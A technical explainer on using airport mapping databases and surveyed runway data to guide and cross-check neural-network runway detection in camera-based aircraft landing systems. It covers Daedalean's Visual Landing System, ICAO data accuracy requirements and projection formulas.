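# Using airport mapping databases to guide and check neural runway detection

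## How a camera landing system works and what a map can tell it

A camera-based landing system uses pictures from a forward-facing camera to work out where an aircraft is relative to a runway. A computer finds the runway in each picture, measures its outline and converts the measurements into a distance, a height and an offset from the centre line. A pilot can read these figures on a display, or an autopilot can steer by them. The component that finds the runway is usually a neural network, a program that learns from example images instead of following hand-written rules.

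An airliner that lands itself today normally depends on the instrument landing system (ILS), a set of radio antennas beside the runway. Its localizer signal shows how far the aircraft is left or right of the centre line, and its glideslope signal shows how far it is above or below the descent path. Landing and slowing to taxi speed with no pilot input requires Category III, the most demanding version, which few airports can justify paying for. Airbus aircraft fly to nearly 4,000 airports, of which fewer than 1,000 have any ILS and fewer than 100 have Category III, according to *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing*, an undated article from Acubed, Airbus's innovation centre in California. Global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS and Galileo, can also guide an approach, but people can jam or spoof their signals. A camera does not need ground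 antennas or satellites.

Unlike most objects that neural networks are used to detect, runways stay in place and have been surveyed. States publish their coordinates and dimensions, which data suppliers build into onboard databases. The most detailed kind is the airport mapping database, which describes an airport's runways, taxiways and other features as surveyed points, lines and polygons. Given an estimate of the aircraft's position, the landing system can therefore calculate where the runway should appear in the camera image before a network processes it.

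### From picture to position

Most designs split the job into three stages, as described in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025). First, a detection network draws a box around the runway, and the software cuts out that part of the image. Next, a second network locates keypoints in the cut-out. These are identifiable points on the runway, typically its four corners. Finally, a geometric calculation uses the keypoints' positions in the image and in the real world to work out the aircraft's pose.

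An aircraft's pose is its position and orientation, described by six numbers. Three give its position relative to the runway, usually measured from the threshold, where the part of the runway available for landing begins. The other three give its orientation, or attitude: how far the nose points up or down, how far the wings tilt, and which way the aircraft faces.

Mistakes in the first stage affect the last. If the box cuts off part of the runway, the second network may miss corners, and Zouzou and colleagues consider pose estimates unreliable with fewer than three corners visible. If the box is too large, the runway fills a small part of the cut-out and resizing blurs the detail. They therefore count a detection as robust only when the box completely covers the true runway box and fits it closely.

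The camera image often shows little detail of the runway. If the image is 1024 pixels across and covers a 60° field of view, the near end of a 45 m wide runway is only about 11 pixels wide from 2 nautical miles (3.7 km) away. An error of one pixel is then nearly a tenth of the runway's width.

A network that handles these stages well at the airports it trained on may still do badly elsewhere. It learns whatever patterns in its training images help it give the right answer, and some of these are specific to the place, such as the colour of the surrounding fields, a nearby road or the local light. Acubed's engineers began with a few landings at Toulouse, and warned that a network trained on one runway will overfit, learning that runway's peculiarities and failing on others. Zouzou and colleagues list sensitivity to such shifts in the data among the basic weaknesses of neural networks. The usual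 remedy is more varied data. In *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* (Scerri, 2025), the chief executive of the Swiss avionics company Daedalean described dividing the world into regions and flying aircraft across Europe and the United States to collect images of each kind of terrain. That is expensive, and no collection includes every airport.

### What the network has to learn

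A map could reduce how much of what the network learns has to generalize from one airport to another. The only part of the landing problem that requires learning is deciding which pixels belong to a runway, including in haze, in low sun or when trees hide one corner. No database records how the runway looks at the moment of landing, or whether there is a truck on it. But the runway's location, direction, width, length and slope have already been measured, so the system could look them up instead of estimating them from an image.

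Acubed's early network departed from the three-stage design and lacked that separation. It output the distance to the runway and the localizer and glideslope deviations directly, alongside its boxes. On synthetic images, the distances were typically within a few percent of the truth. The angles were harder, because an error of even 0.1° matters when the whole glideslope range is only ±0.7°. A single camera image cannot distinguish a wide runway far away from a narrow one close by, so a network that outputs distance directly has to rely on cues such as typical runway widths, which it learns from its training airports. Acubed listed runway dimensions, airport layouts and nonstandard glideslopes as inputs to add later, and expected them to improve performance across airports.

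The same team was already using surveyed ground positions to make training data, because marking runways in images by hand was too slow and a person could not annotate distance or glideslope. The engineers took the world coordinates of runways and their markings from satellite imagery, and the aircraft's position and attitude from its flight records, then calculated the pixels where each runway should appear. This calculation can also guide the network if it runs in flight, before the network produces its output.

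### Before the network reports, or after

A landing system can use runway data at two points. A map prior is a prediction made from runway data before the software interprets the image, and it limits or weights the network's possible outputs. A cross-check tests whether the network's output agrees with runway data or with another navigation source.

A map prior needs the aircraft's rough position and attitude to calculate where the runway should appear in the image. Position usually comes from GNSS. Attitude comes from inertial navigation, which uses gyroscopes and accelerometers to track the aircraft's rotation and acceleration. If satellite signals fail, the same sensors can keep updating the position for a while, but the error grows over time. The simplest prior indicates only whether any runway could be in view. A more specific one marks out the part of the image where a particular runway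 must lie.

A cross-check needs a detection to test, but it doesn't always need the aircraft's position. A runway of known length and width can take only certain shapes in a camera's image, so if the four reported corners don't fit any possible viewpoint, at least one must be wrong. Other cross-checks compare the pose calculated from the image with the position from GNSS.

A wrong prior can hide the real runway by directing the search to the wrong part of the image, while a wrong cross-check leaves the detection intact but may reject a good one or pass a bad one. Using both takes some care, because if a prior has confined the network to one region, finding the runway there is weak evidence that the region was right.

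One reason to fit a camera is to have something that still works when satellite navigation (GNSS) fails, but a prior calculated from GNSS makes the system depend on it again. How much this matters depends on how the prior is used. A large position error is tolerable when the prior is used to check whether any runway could be in view, but not when it sets a tight search region.

### The Daedalean Visual Landing System

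The best-documented public example of a landing system that combines neural networks with runway data is the Visual Landing System, which the company Daedalean developed for small private aircraft. Daedalean studied it with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from September 2020 to September 2021. On 31 March 2021, the company flew it in a Cessna 182 along Florida's Atlantic coast with FAA staff on board. The test used runways both in and outside the networks' training data. The main source is *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021), a 140-page report by Daedalean's engineers that the FAA published.

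The system was designed for daylight and good visibility, on hard-surfaced runways with clear markings, between 2 and 0.3 nautical miles from the threshold. It was not intended to cover the last half-kilometre, although the prototype kept giving guidance down to touchdown in Florida. The engineers considered showing the guidance on a pilot's display or feeding it directly to an autopilot.

The design is a variant of the three stages. A 12-megapixel camera takes six pictures a second. A detection network finds the runways in view, and a tracker, which is ordinary software, follows each one from frame to frame. Once somebody selects a runway, the software enlarges the box around it to three times its size and shrinks the image inside to 128 by 128 pixels for the second network.

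That network reports six quantities instead of corners: the two image coordinates of the vanishing point, where the runway's sidelines would meet if extended; three angles that describe how the runway lies in the picture; and the distance in pixels from the vanishing point to the threshold. Ordinary software with a fixed formula converts these quantities into a pose, and a filter smooths the results over time. Balduzzi and colleagues objected to using corners alone because trees can hide them and the near ones leave the picture once the aircraft passes the threshold. Also, the calculated height depends on the angle between the sidelines, so a small error at one corner can become a large error in height.

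Runway data comes in at the conversion and at the choice of runway. Each entry in the onboard database has four fields:

| Field | Content | Use in the system |
|---|---|---|
| Name | A unique, readable identifier | Lets a pilot or flight plan select the runway |
| Coordinates | Positions of both ends in WGS84, the reference frame GPS uses | Match a runway in the image to the selected one |
| Width | Width of the runway | Sets the scale, so that pixels become metres |
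| Slope | Height difference between the ends, divided by length | Corrects the altitude and the glide slope |

This is far less than an airport mapping database holds. There is no separate field for length, which can be calculated from the two ends. Balduzzi and colleagues also define the threshold more simply than usual, as whichever end of the runway is closest to the aircraft. At many airports the landing threshold is further along the runway, and a builder who mixed the two definitions would misplace the aircraft by that distance.

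The database contains little data, but the system needs it to give guidance. The detector can highlight runways on the display without it. Guidance starts only after a pilot or flight plan has selected a runway and the software has matched it to a database entry, because the system needs the runway's width and slope. A runway missing from the database gets no guidance, even if it is clear in the camera image. The engineers thought later versions might estimate width and slope from onboard sensors instead of using the database.

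Balduzzi and colleagues also describe a map prior, though they don't use the term. A rough pose from GNSS and inertial sensors shows whether the aircraft is within the system's operating limits. Combined with the database, it also shows whether a runway could be in the current image. This check was part of a group of monitors meant to catch images unlike those the networks had trained on. The monitors were unfinished in March 2021 and the team switched them off for the Florida flights, so the flights did not test this check. During the flights, the system used GPS only to help choose the runway initially, and the team recorded GPS positions for later comparison.

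The people on board did much of the checking afterwards. The display drew the detected edges over the camera picture, and the engineers argued that if this outline looked right, the pose must be right too, provided that the database was correct. That condition matters because on one Florida approach the outline matched the runway perfectly even though the database had the wrong width.

The landing system did not become Daedalean's first product. By June 2025 the company was seeking approval for a system that spots other aircraft, and expected to receive it by the end of that year, according to AIN's *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight* (2025). The article, which Daedalean sponsored, also acknowledged that regulators had not yet certified any safety-critical AI system for civil aviation. Landing guidance was still in development. A test helicopter had used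 it with a printed marker on the landing site, which is a very different target from a runway.

In August 2025 the drone maker Destinus agreed to buy Daedalean. Destinus told the trade publication AIN that its own focus was on uncrewed aircraft, "primarily for the defense sector" (*Drone Developer Destinus Buys Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Daedalean*, 2025). Destinus (2026) announced on 5 January that it had completed the purchase for 180 million Swiss francs, about $225 million. It promised to continue the civil work and speed up military uses, and moved Daedalean's former chief executive to a post running military programmes. The announcement describes Daedalean's technology as certified without naming a product or a certificate, and does not mention the Visual Landing System.

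### Where things stand in 2026

The most prominent current effort is the Vision Landing Application, which Airbus demonstrated at the VivaTech fair in Paris in June 2026. The software analyses runway features from onboard cameras in real time. Airbus wants it to provide an additional, independent source of position that could allow automatic landing at airports without advanced ground equipment. The company says the software is still in research and "far from commercial certification".

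The work began in 2018 with ATTOL, a taxi, take-off and landing project which used Acubed's network. DragonFly followed in 2020 and addressed bad weather, late runway alignments and unequipped airfields. Optimate, launched in 2023, is meant to end with an A350 test aircraft completing an automated gate-to-gate mission.

How these systems use runway data is not public. Airbus does not disclose whether the Vision Landing Application looks up a runway's coordinates or width, or what it would do if the database and the camera disagreed. Airbus's autonomy lead, Matthieu Gallas, told Wormald in *Airbus's edge-AI vision could help pilots land jets without ground assistance* that the technology uses several types of camera, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), high-precision satellite positioning and AI algorithms. He did not mention a runway database. Airbus probably uses one, since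 Acubed had planned years earlier to feed in runway dimensions, but that is a guess. Airbus also does not fully explain what it means by "independent". A position calculated from a camera and a stored runway record is independent of GNSS only if GNSS was not used to choose the record or narrow the search.

In more recent FAA-sponsored research, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) study a hypothetical system that uses three cameras to line the aircraft up with the runway centre line after touchdown. They assume the strictest level of design assurance, which applies to functions whose failure could be catastrophic, and work out what arguments would justify trusting a neural network for such a function. The paper focuses on the safety argument, so it does not replace the Daedalean report as a public account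 of how a landing system uses runway data on the approach.

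## Choosing runway and terrain data

Almost any source of runway data can supply the few fields that Daedalean's Visual Landing System needed. The sources differ in what else they include, how accurate their data must be, and which airports they cover. Most of the rules for this data come from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation standards, and from two industry bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe. RTCA and EUROCAE publish matching standards under different numbers, so the airport mapping standard is DO-272 at RTCA and ED-99 at EUROCAE.

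### What each source records

| Source | What it records of a runway | Who makes it | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport mapping database (DO-272/ED-99) | Full outline, thresholds, markings, shoulders, displaced areas, centre-line points | Data suppliers and some states | Mainly larger airports |
| Navigation database (ARINC 424) | Threshold position and elevation, bearing, length, width, displaced distance | Data suppliers; the FAA for the United States | Worldwide, mainly airports with instrument approaches |
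| State publication (ICAO Annex 15 and PANS-AIM) | Thresholds, bearing, length, width, declared distances | Each state's aeronautical information service | The airports that state publishes |
| FAA airport data | Both ends, displaced thresholds, elevations, length, width, type of marking | The FAA, partly from airport surveys | United States |
| OurAirports | Both ends, elevations, length, width, displaced distance, with many blanks | Volunteers | Tens of thousands of airfields worldwide |

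Only the mapping database contains the runway's outline. EUROCONTROL (2013), the European air traffic management organisation, listed 40 feature types in draft guidelines for converting ED-99 data to another format. The runway consists of one or more polygons called runway elements. Thresholds, painted markings, shoulders and displaced areas (the pavement before a threshold that lies further along the runway) are separate features, as are blast pads, which protect the ground from jet exhaust. The 2011 edition of ED-99 added centre-line points.

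In camera images taken from a distance, a paved shoulder or blast pad can look like part of the runway, and a network may place the runway corners at the edge of the pavement instead of the edge of the runway. If the database stores the two edges separately, software can test which one the network probably found.

An airliner's flight computer uses a navigation database to follow routes and approaches. The database's format, ARINC 424, dates from 1975 and gives each item a fixed record of 132 characters. This record has room for a runway's main numbers but not its outline, so a builder has to calculate the corners by measuring half the runway's width to each side of the centre line at both ends. Commercial suppliers sell worldwide databases, and the FAA offers a free one for the United States in an older edition of the format.

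Much of the suppliers' data starts in the Aeronautical Information Publication, the reference work that each state issues for pilots and airlines. ICAO's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services* (2018), known as PANS-AIM, requires the digital version to include at least each runway's length, width, surface and strength, and the bearing, threshold and declared distances for each landing direction. The required data does not include slope, centre-line points or the far end of the runway. The two thresholds mark the runway's ends only if neither is displaced.

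FAA airport data is the obvious starting point for work in the United States, partly because it often gives the source and date of a runway end's coordinates. OurAirports, a free file that anyone can edit, is useful for a first experiment across many countries, but nobody guarantees its accuracy or checks it to an aviation standard.

There is no public count of airports that have a mapping database. The ICAO provisions quoted in EUROCONTROL's *General requirements*, an online guide to mapping data, are weak. Annex 15 only recommends mapping data for airports in regular international use, and Annex 14 lets states decide which airports are relevant. In May 2026, ICAO (2026) reported that its information management panel still saw a need to promote digital data sets, including mapping databases. Coverage is therefore likely to be thinnest at small airports without an ILS, where a camera system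 would be most useful. A builder should compare a supplier's airport list with the planned destinations before designing anything that depends on polygons.

### The current mapping standard

The current European edition is ED-99D, published on 1 October 2015. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-44*, gives June 2029 as the target for its successor, ED-99E. The American counterpart, DO-272D, dates from 22 September 2015, and the standards catalogue GlobalSpec still lists it as the most current. An ICAO note quoted by EUROCONTROL refers to older editions, so a contract should name the exact revision.

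A companion standard, DO-291C/ED-119C, covers the exchange of mapping, terrain and obstacle data. According to EUROCAE (2015), it includes an example data schema but does not require a particular physical file format. Two compliant suppliers can therefore deliver files that need different software to read.

Mapping databases come in three quality classes, fine, medium and coarse, and DO-272/ED-99 gives the numerical limits for each. EUROCONTROL notes that ICAO's own accuracy figures mostly correspond to fine, and that a medium or coarse database may not meet them. A class name is still a poor basis for a camera system's error budget, so the builder should ask for the accuracy in metres of the features the system will use.

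EUROCONTROL also distinguishes aerodrome mapping data, which states provide under ICAO's rules, from an aerodrome mapping database, which has to meet the industry standard. A supplier can build the second from the first, but converting between the two formats may lose information, including some of ED-99's rules about how features relate to one another. A builder who converts a database should recheck the result, starting with whether each threshold still lies on its runway.

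### Required accuracy, resolution and integrity

ICAO sets its requirements in an aeronautical data catalogue, an appendix to PANS-AIM. States then copy the catalogue into their own rules. The figures below appear in both the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/938* (2022) and the *Aeronautical Data Catalogue* (2024) issued by Malaysia's civil aviation authority, CAAM.

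| Value | Accuracy | Publication resolution | Integrity class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold position | 1 m | 1/100 arc-second | Critical |
| Runway end position | 1 m | 1/100 arc-second | Critical |
| Runway length | 1 m | 1 m or 1 ft | Critical |
| Runway width | 1 m | 1 m or 1 ft | Essential |
| Threshold elevation, precision approach | 0.25 m | 0.1 m or 0.1 ft | Critical |
| Threshold elevation, non-precision approach | 0.5 m | 1 m or 1 ft | Essential |
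| Centre-line point, position | 1 m | None given | Critical |
| Centre-line point, elevation | 0.25 m | None given | Critical |
| True bearing | 0.01° | 0.01° | Routine |
| Runway outline, markings, slope | None given | None given | None given |

An accuracy requirement sets how close a value must be to the truth. According to an FAA survey standard, it needs three parts: the permitted error, the point from which to measure it, and the probability of staying within it. For the runway values above, ICAO sets the probability at 95%. A threshold position that just meets the requirement therefore has a 5% chance of being more than 1 m out, with no limit on how large the error could be in that case.

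A coordinate's resolution is the step size of its last digit. At a resolution of a hundredth of an arc-second, about 0.3 m of latitude, rounding adds little to a permitted error of 1 m. Charts are only required to give thresholds to a whole arc-second, about 31 m, so their coordinates are too coarse for a builder to copy.

A runway's published bearing can be more accurate than one calculated from its two ends, although the published bearing belongs to the lowest integrity class. An error of 0.01° in the bearing moves the far end of the 3,000 m example runway sideways by about 0.5 m. If a builder calculates the bearing from two ends that are each 1 m out sideways, in opposite directions, the error is nearly 0.04°. It makes sense to calculate the bearing, compare it with the published one and investigate any large difference.

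Elevations need care because published elevations and GNSS heights start from different surfaces. States publish elevation above mean sea level, while GNSS receivers calculate height above a smooth mathematical ellipsoid. The difference is the geoid undulation:

height above ellipsoid = elevation above sea level + geoid undulation

In much of western Europe the undulation is between 40 and 50 m. The catalogue requires states to supply it at each threshold, to the same accuracy as the elevation. Many receivers can also use their own geoid model to output a height above sea level, so the software must identify which height it is receiving. Otherwise it may apply the correction twice or not at all.

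### What an integrity figure promises

ICAO defines data integrity as the degree of assurance that a value "has not been lost or altered" since it was recorded, except by an authorised change. The three integrity classes depend on the probability that using a corrupted value would put a safe flight and landing severely at risk. That probability is high for critical data, low for essential data, and very low for routine data.

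ICAO's current definitions of the classes contain no numbers, but older rules did, and engineers still quote 1 in 100 million for critical data. This is the maximum chance of undetected corruption in a given value if everyone in the chain handles the data as required. Corruption includes a digit that changes in transmission, a record that a program truncates, or a typing error when someone copies a table by hand.

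A cyclic redundancy check is the usual protection against accidental changes. The sender's software runs a fixed calculation on the data and attaches the short result, and the recipient repeats the calculation and compares the two results. A 32-bit check misses about one in 4.3 billion random corruptions. An attacker who deliberately changes the data can also recalculate the result, so ICAO's procedures also call for cryptographic methods such as message authentication codes and digital certificates.

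None of these methods can show that the original value was right. If a surveyor records a width of 60 m for a 45 m runway, they only ensure that the aircraft receives 60 m. They also cannot detect that the airport has moved the threshold since the survey.

The published Malaysian and European catalogues disagree on the accuracy required for the highest point of the touchdown zone. The Malaysian version requires 0.25 m or 1 ft, while the European version requires 0.25 m or 0.25 ft. One foot is 0.30 m and a quarter of a foot is 0.08 m, so the two European values differ by a factor of more than three. At least one version probably contains a copying error, which a checksum would not catch because the downloaded file would still match the published one.

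### From surveyor to aircraft

Data on a runway's width passes through several organisations before it reaches a landing system. A surveyor first measures the runway, and EUROCONTROL (2021) specifies how to originate data that meets the quality requirements. The surveyor's figures then go to the state's aeronautical information service, with a record of who created or changed the data and when. Coordinates must use WGS84.

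The state's service must then verify and validate the data it receives. ICAO's examples of verification include comparing the data with an independent source and repeating a calculation on a different system. Validation can mean testing that a value falls within an expected range, and a flight check may help for critical data. If coordinates miss the required accuracy, the state must mark them, either with an asterisk on paper or by giving the actual accuracy, and a program that imports only the digits would lose that warning.

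DO-200B, or ED-76A in Europe, governs the next part of the chain, where companies turn published data into databases for aircraft. It covers receiving the data, assembling it from several sources, translating and selecting it, and formatting and distributing it. It requires the users of the data to define the quality they need, and each company in the chain to show that its processes preserve that quality, but it does not set the accuracy of a runway width. ICAO's definition of data quality is a convenient checklist, covering accuracy, resolution, integrity, traceability, timeliness, completeness and format.

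In the United States, the FAA can recognise a company's processes with a Letter of Acceptance, and its *AC 20-153B* explains how to apply for one using DO-200B. The data supplier Jeppesen describes two types of letter. Type 1 is based on data requirements that the supplier has agreed with its customers, while Type 2 also covers whether the data suits particular equipment. The avionics maker Avidyne holds a Type 2 letter where one applies. According to its *Aeronautical Database Declarations*, Avidyne defines the format and quality of the databases its equipment uses and holds outside suppliers to the same requirements.

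A company that builds a camera landing system would be in Avidyne's position. It could not assume a database is good enough because the supplier has a letter, since the letter covers the supplier's processes for stated requirements. If nobody has asked for a runway width accurate to 0.2 m, the supplier has no reason to provide it. ICAO also leaves final users responsible for checking the accuracy and integrity of the data they receive.

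ED-76B replaced ED-76A as the processing standard in June 2024, and EUROCAE issued a correction that December. DO-200C is the American equivalent. For navigation databases, EUROCAE (2025) has published ED-77B, which helps users write data requirements under the new edition. The FAA guidance in AC 20-153B refers to DO-200B, so an applicant needs to agree with the certifying authority on which edition applies.

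### Terrain and obstacles

Runway data describes the runway but not the hill, trees or buildings that might hide it. DO-276/ED-98 sets the requirements for terrain and obstacle data, and revision C, from October 2015, is current. Both it and ICAO grade the data by area, with stricter requirements near the runway. CAAM gives these figures for terrain:

| | Area 1 | Area 2 | Area 3 | Area 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
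| Where | The whole state | Around the airport | Beside runways and taxiways | Before the threshold of a Category II or III runway |
| Distance between points | About 90 m | About 30 m | About 20 m | About 9 m |
| Vertical accuracy | 30 m | 3 m | 0.5 m | 1 m |
| Horizontal accuracy | 50 m | 5 m | 0.5 m | 2.5 m |
| Integrity class | Routine | Essential | Essential | Essential |

Area 2 is the most useful for an approach. All terrain within 10 km of the airport's reference point has to meet its requirements. Further out, to 45 km or the edge of the airport's controlled airspace if that is nearer, the requirements apply only to terrain that rises more than 120 m above the lowest runway. Area 4 is more detailed but small, and it covers only runways equipped for Category II or III landings, where a camera is least needed. It extends 900 m before the threshold and 60 m to each side of the extended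 centre line.

The terrain figures use a 90% confidence level and the runway figures use 95%, so the two are not directly comparable. If the errors follow a normal distribution, 3 m at 90% is about 3.6 m at 95%, which makes a threshold elevation accurate to 0.5 m about seven times as accurate as Area 2 terrain data. A 30 m grid also has only one or two points across a 45 m runway, so a system should take the runway's height from runway data and use the terrain model only for the surroundings.

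Terrain models also differ in which surface they record. A bare-earth model excludes vegetation and buildings, while a surface model records whatever the instrument detected first from above, such as treetops. ICAO accepts bare earth, the top of the canopy or something in between, but requires each data set to be labeled with the surface it contains. A supplier may call either type a "digital elevation model", so that name does not identify the surface.

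A surface model is better than a bare-earth model for predicting what the camera can see, because it includes trees that could block the view. For example, if the line of sight to the near corner of the runway slopes at 3°, a 20 m tree on that line can hide the corner when the tree is within about 380 m of it, because 20 m divided by the tangent of 3° is 382 m. A bare-earth model would show a clear view. Bare earth is usually better for calculating height above the ground, for example to compare with a radio altimeter, although the altimeter may pick up reflections from dense trees.

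Buildings and masts belong in a separate obstacle data set. Around an airport, their positions must be accurate to 5 m horizontally and 3 m vertically. Elsewhere in the country, ICAO requires data only for obstacles at least 100 m high.

### Where the requirements fall short for a camera

ICAO's list of intended uses for mapping data includes moving maps that show pilots their own position, taxiway guidance, warnings of traffic on the runway, chart production, flight simulators, and synthetic vision, which draws an artificial view of the outside world. It does not include measuring the aircraft's position from a camera image. Most of the figures are good enough to predict roughly where the runway will appear in the image, but difficulties arise when the system uses the runway to measure the aircraft's position.

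Width is the biggest concern. An error of 1 m in the width of a 45 m runway would make a camera system that calculates distance from width wrong by 2.2%, or about 80 m at 2 nautical miles, though a pilot looking at a moving map would not notice it. Rounding alone can use up much of the allowed error. A database that records a 150 ft (45.72 m) runway as 45 m wide is already 1.6% out. ICAO puts runway length in the critical integrity class but width in the essential class, which is too low for this purpose. A camera builder should probably treat both as critical.

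The catalogue also gives the "declared" width for performance calculations, whereas a network may detect the edge of the pavement or the painted side stripe, which are in different places at some airports. The builder needs to choose one of these edges, label the training images to match and obtain a width measured between the same edges. Modern surveying can be accurate enough for this. The FAA's survey standard uses 10 cm as its example of an accuracy requirement.

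The ICAO catalogue gives no accuracy figures for the runway outline or markings, so a state can meet the catalogue's numerical requirements without showing that its runway polygon is accurate. This matters if the system uses corners directly from the polygon or adds markings such as the threshold stripes as extra keypoints. For a supplier's mapping database, DO-272/ED-99 provides some of the missing limits.

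Elevation requirements are weakest for runways with only a non-precision approach, where a camera would help most because there is no glideslope. The threshold elevation of these runways can have an error of 0.5 m and then be rounded to the nearest metre for publication. A runway with a precision approach, such as an ILS, needs a threshold elevation accurate to 0.25 m and published to 0.1 m. On a 3° descent, a height error of 0.5 m moves the point where the aircraft reaches the runway by nearly 10 m. The requirements include no separate figure for slope, so centre-line elevations are preferable where a source provides them.

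Finally, the requirements limit each point's error relative to the Earth, but a camera is more sensitive to errors between points on the same runway. If a survey places the entire runway 1 m too far east, the calculated position relative to the runway is still correct, and the mistake appears only in a comparison with GNSS. If the survey misplaces only one corner by 1 m, the runway has the wrong shape, and the pose calculation will turn some of that error into a false position or attitude. A data specification for a camera should therefore limit both kinds of error.

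### Which source to use

The choice of data depends on what the system does with it. A wide gate can tolerate errors that would spoil a pose calculation, and a corner test needs the runway's shape but not its absolute position. Two databases may not be independent, because both suppliers may have started from the same state publication. To check width independently, the builder needs a separate survey or a measurement from aerial imagery.

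| Use | Data needed | Suitable source | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gating | Both ends, width, elevation and geoid undulation | Navigation database or state publication; OurAirports for research only | Add a surface terrain model and obstacle data if something could hide the runway |
| Pose calculation | Corners, width, threshold elevations and centre-line profile | Fine-quality mapping database; otherwise surveyed state or FAA data | Treat width as critical and measure it between the edges the network detects |
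| Corner test | Length, width, displaced thresholds and slope | Mapping database outline, or dimensions from a state publication | Check the width separately, because one wrong value can pass both the pose calculation and the test |

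## Predicting where the runway should appear in the image

The prediction needs the positions of the runway's corners, the aircraft's pose and a description of the camera. Acubed used the same calculation to label training images. Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2025) also used it to label the synthetic images in *LARD*, a public collection of runway images. They knew the camera's pose exactly because they had chosen it. In flight the pose comes from sensors, and any sensor error moves the predicted runway in the image.

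### From latitude and longitude to pixels

The software first converts each latitude φ, longitude λ and height h into distances from the Earth's centre:

N = a / √(1 − e² sin² φ)

X = (N + h) cos φ cos λ

Y = (N + h) cos φ sin λ

Z = (N (1 − e²) + h) sin φ

Here a is the Earth's equatorial radius in WGS84, 6,378,137 m, and e², which describes how much the Earth is flattened, is 0.00669438. Longitude is positive to the east. The height must be measured above the ellipsoid, not taken from the elevation on a map, according to coordinate notes from the US Naval Postgraduate School. X, Y and Z can reach millions of metres, where 32-bit floating-point numbers can be half a metre apart, so this step needs 64-bit arithmetic.

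The next step moves the origin to the centre of the threshold. The software subtracts the threshold's X, Y and Z from those of each point, and turns the differences ΔX, ΔY and ΔZ into distances east, north and up, using the threshold's latitude and longitude:

east = −sin λ ΔX + cos λ ΔY

north = −sin φ cos λ ΔX − sin φ sin λ ΔY + cos φ ΔZ

up = cos φ cos λ ΔX + cos φ sin λ ΔY + sin φ ΔZ

A rotation by the runway's true bearing β then lines the axes up with the runway:

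along = east sin β + north cos β

right = east cos β − north sin β

In this frame, the example runway's near corners are at 0 m along and 22.5 m to either side, and its far corners are at 3,000 m along. A builder could skip the Earth-centred step and treat the area as flat, because at 2 nautical miles the Earth's surface has curved about 1.1 m below the flat plane, which causes an error of only a quarter of a pixel.

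Axis directions vary between papers. *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues, 2023) also puts the origin at the centre of the threshold, but its axes point backward, left and up. Code that mixes two conventions can produce a mirrored runway, which is hard to notice when the aircraft is on the centre line.

To move to the camera's point of view, the software subtracts the camera's position from each corner's position. This leaves a distance x along the runway direction, y to the right and z downward. Three rotations then account for the aircraft's attitude. If the nose points to the right of the runway direction by an angle ψ:

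x₁ = x cos ψ + y sin ψ

y₁ = y cos ψ − x sin ψ

If the nose is pitched up by θ:

x₂ = x₁ cos θ − z sin θ

z₂ = x₁ sin θ + z cos θ

If the right wing is down by ρ:

y₃ = y₁ cos ρ + z₂ sin ρ

z₃ = z₂ cos ρ − y₁ sin ρ

With 5° of pitch and 10° of bank, applying the roll before the pitch, rather than after it, moves the predicted threshold more than 13 pixels sideways in the example camera. Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) met a related problem when they generated camera poses for *LARD 2.0*, the successor to Ducoffe's collection. Rolling and then pitching the aircraft also changed its yaw relative to the runway, so they had to add tolerances to their limits on each angle.

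The camera rarely points exactly where the nose does, so a second set of rotations applies its mounting angles in the same way. *PASS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a simulator for developing camera and inertial landing systems, tilts its camera about 7° downward. Ignoring a tilt of that size would misplace the runway by nearly 110 pixels in the example camera. The camera's position also differs from the aircraft's reported position, which is usually that of the GNSS antenna or the inertial unit. Daedalean mounted its camera under the right wing of the Cessna, and Shoouri and colleagues simulated one on the tail. The software has to rotate the offset between the two positions to match the aircraft's attitude before adding it to the reported position.

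Finally, the software divides by the forward distance to get pixels:

column = 512 + f y / x

row = 512 + f z / x

In these two formulas, x, y and z are the values after all the rotations, and rows count downward from the top. 512 is the middle of a 1024-pixel image, although a real camera's optical centre is usually a few pixels away from it. The formulas use the pinhole model, which treats the lens as a single point. *Probabilistic Parameter Estimators and Calibration Metrics for Pose Estimation from Image Features* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2024) uses the same equation for runway corners, and later uses it in reverse to recover the aircraft's position.

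The focal length f is in pixels, and comes from the image size and the field of view:

f = 512 / tan 30° ≈ 887 pixels

Lens makers give the focal length in millimetres rather than pixels. *NNLander-VeriF* (2022), a method for formally verifying landing networks, converts it to pixels by multiplying by the image's width in pixels and dividing by its width in metres.

The software must reject any corner whose forward distance is zero or negative. Once the aircraft has passed the threshold, the near corners are behind the camera, but the formula still returns pixel coordinates for them, and these can fall inside the image.

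### The example runway in pixels

Suppose the aircraft is on the centre line, with the camera level and pointing along the runway. The 3° path crosses the threshold at a typical height of 15 m. The camera is 209 m above the threshold when it is 2 nautical miles (3,704 m) away, and 44 m above it at 0.3 nautical miles (556 m).

| | 3,704 m from the threshold | 556 m from the threshold |
|---|---|---|
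| Near corners, columns | 506.6 and 517.4 | 476.1 and 547.9 |
| Near corners, row | 562.0 | 582.2 |
| Far corners, columns | 509.0 and 515.0 | 506.4 and 517.6 |
| Far corners, row | 539.6 | 523.0 |
| Width at the threshold | 11 pixels | 72 pixels |
| Height in the image | 22 pixels | 59 pixels |

The runway is 67 times as long as it is wide, but from 2 nautical miles its image is only about twice as tall as it is wide. One row of pixels covers about 74 m of runway at the threshold and about 240 m at the far end. The camera can therefore measure sideways and vertical angles to the runway well, but it can barely detect changes in distance along it.

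The example camera has the same image size and field of view as the one in LARD 2.0. Bougacha and colleagues chose 1024 pixels to keep runways recognisable at 6,000 m, where the example runway would be less than 7 pixels wide.

### How errors move the prediction

Three short formulas give most of the error budget. D is the distance to the threshold and H is the camera's height above it:

shift from a pitch or heading error ε = f tan ε

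shift from a sideways or vertical error s = f s / D

shift from an error s along the approach = f H s / D²

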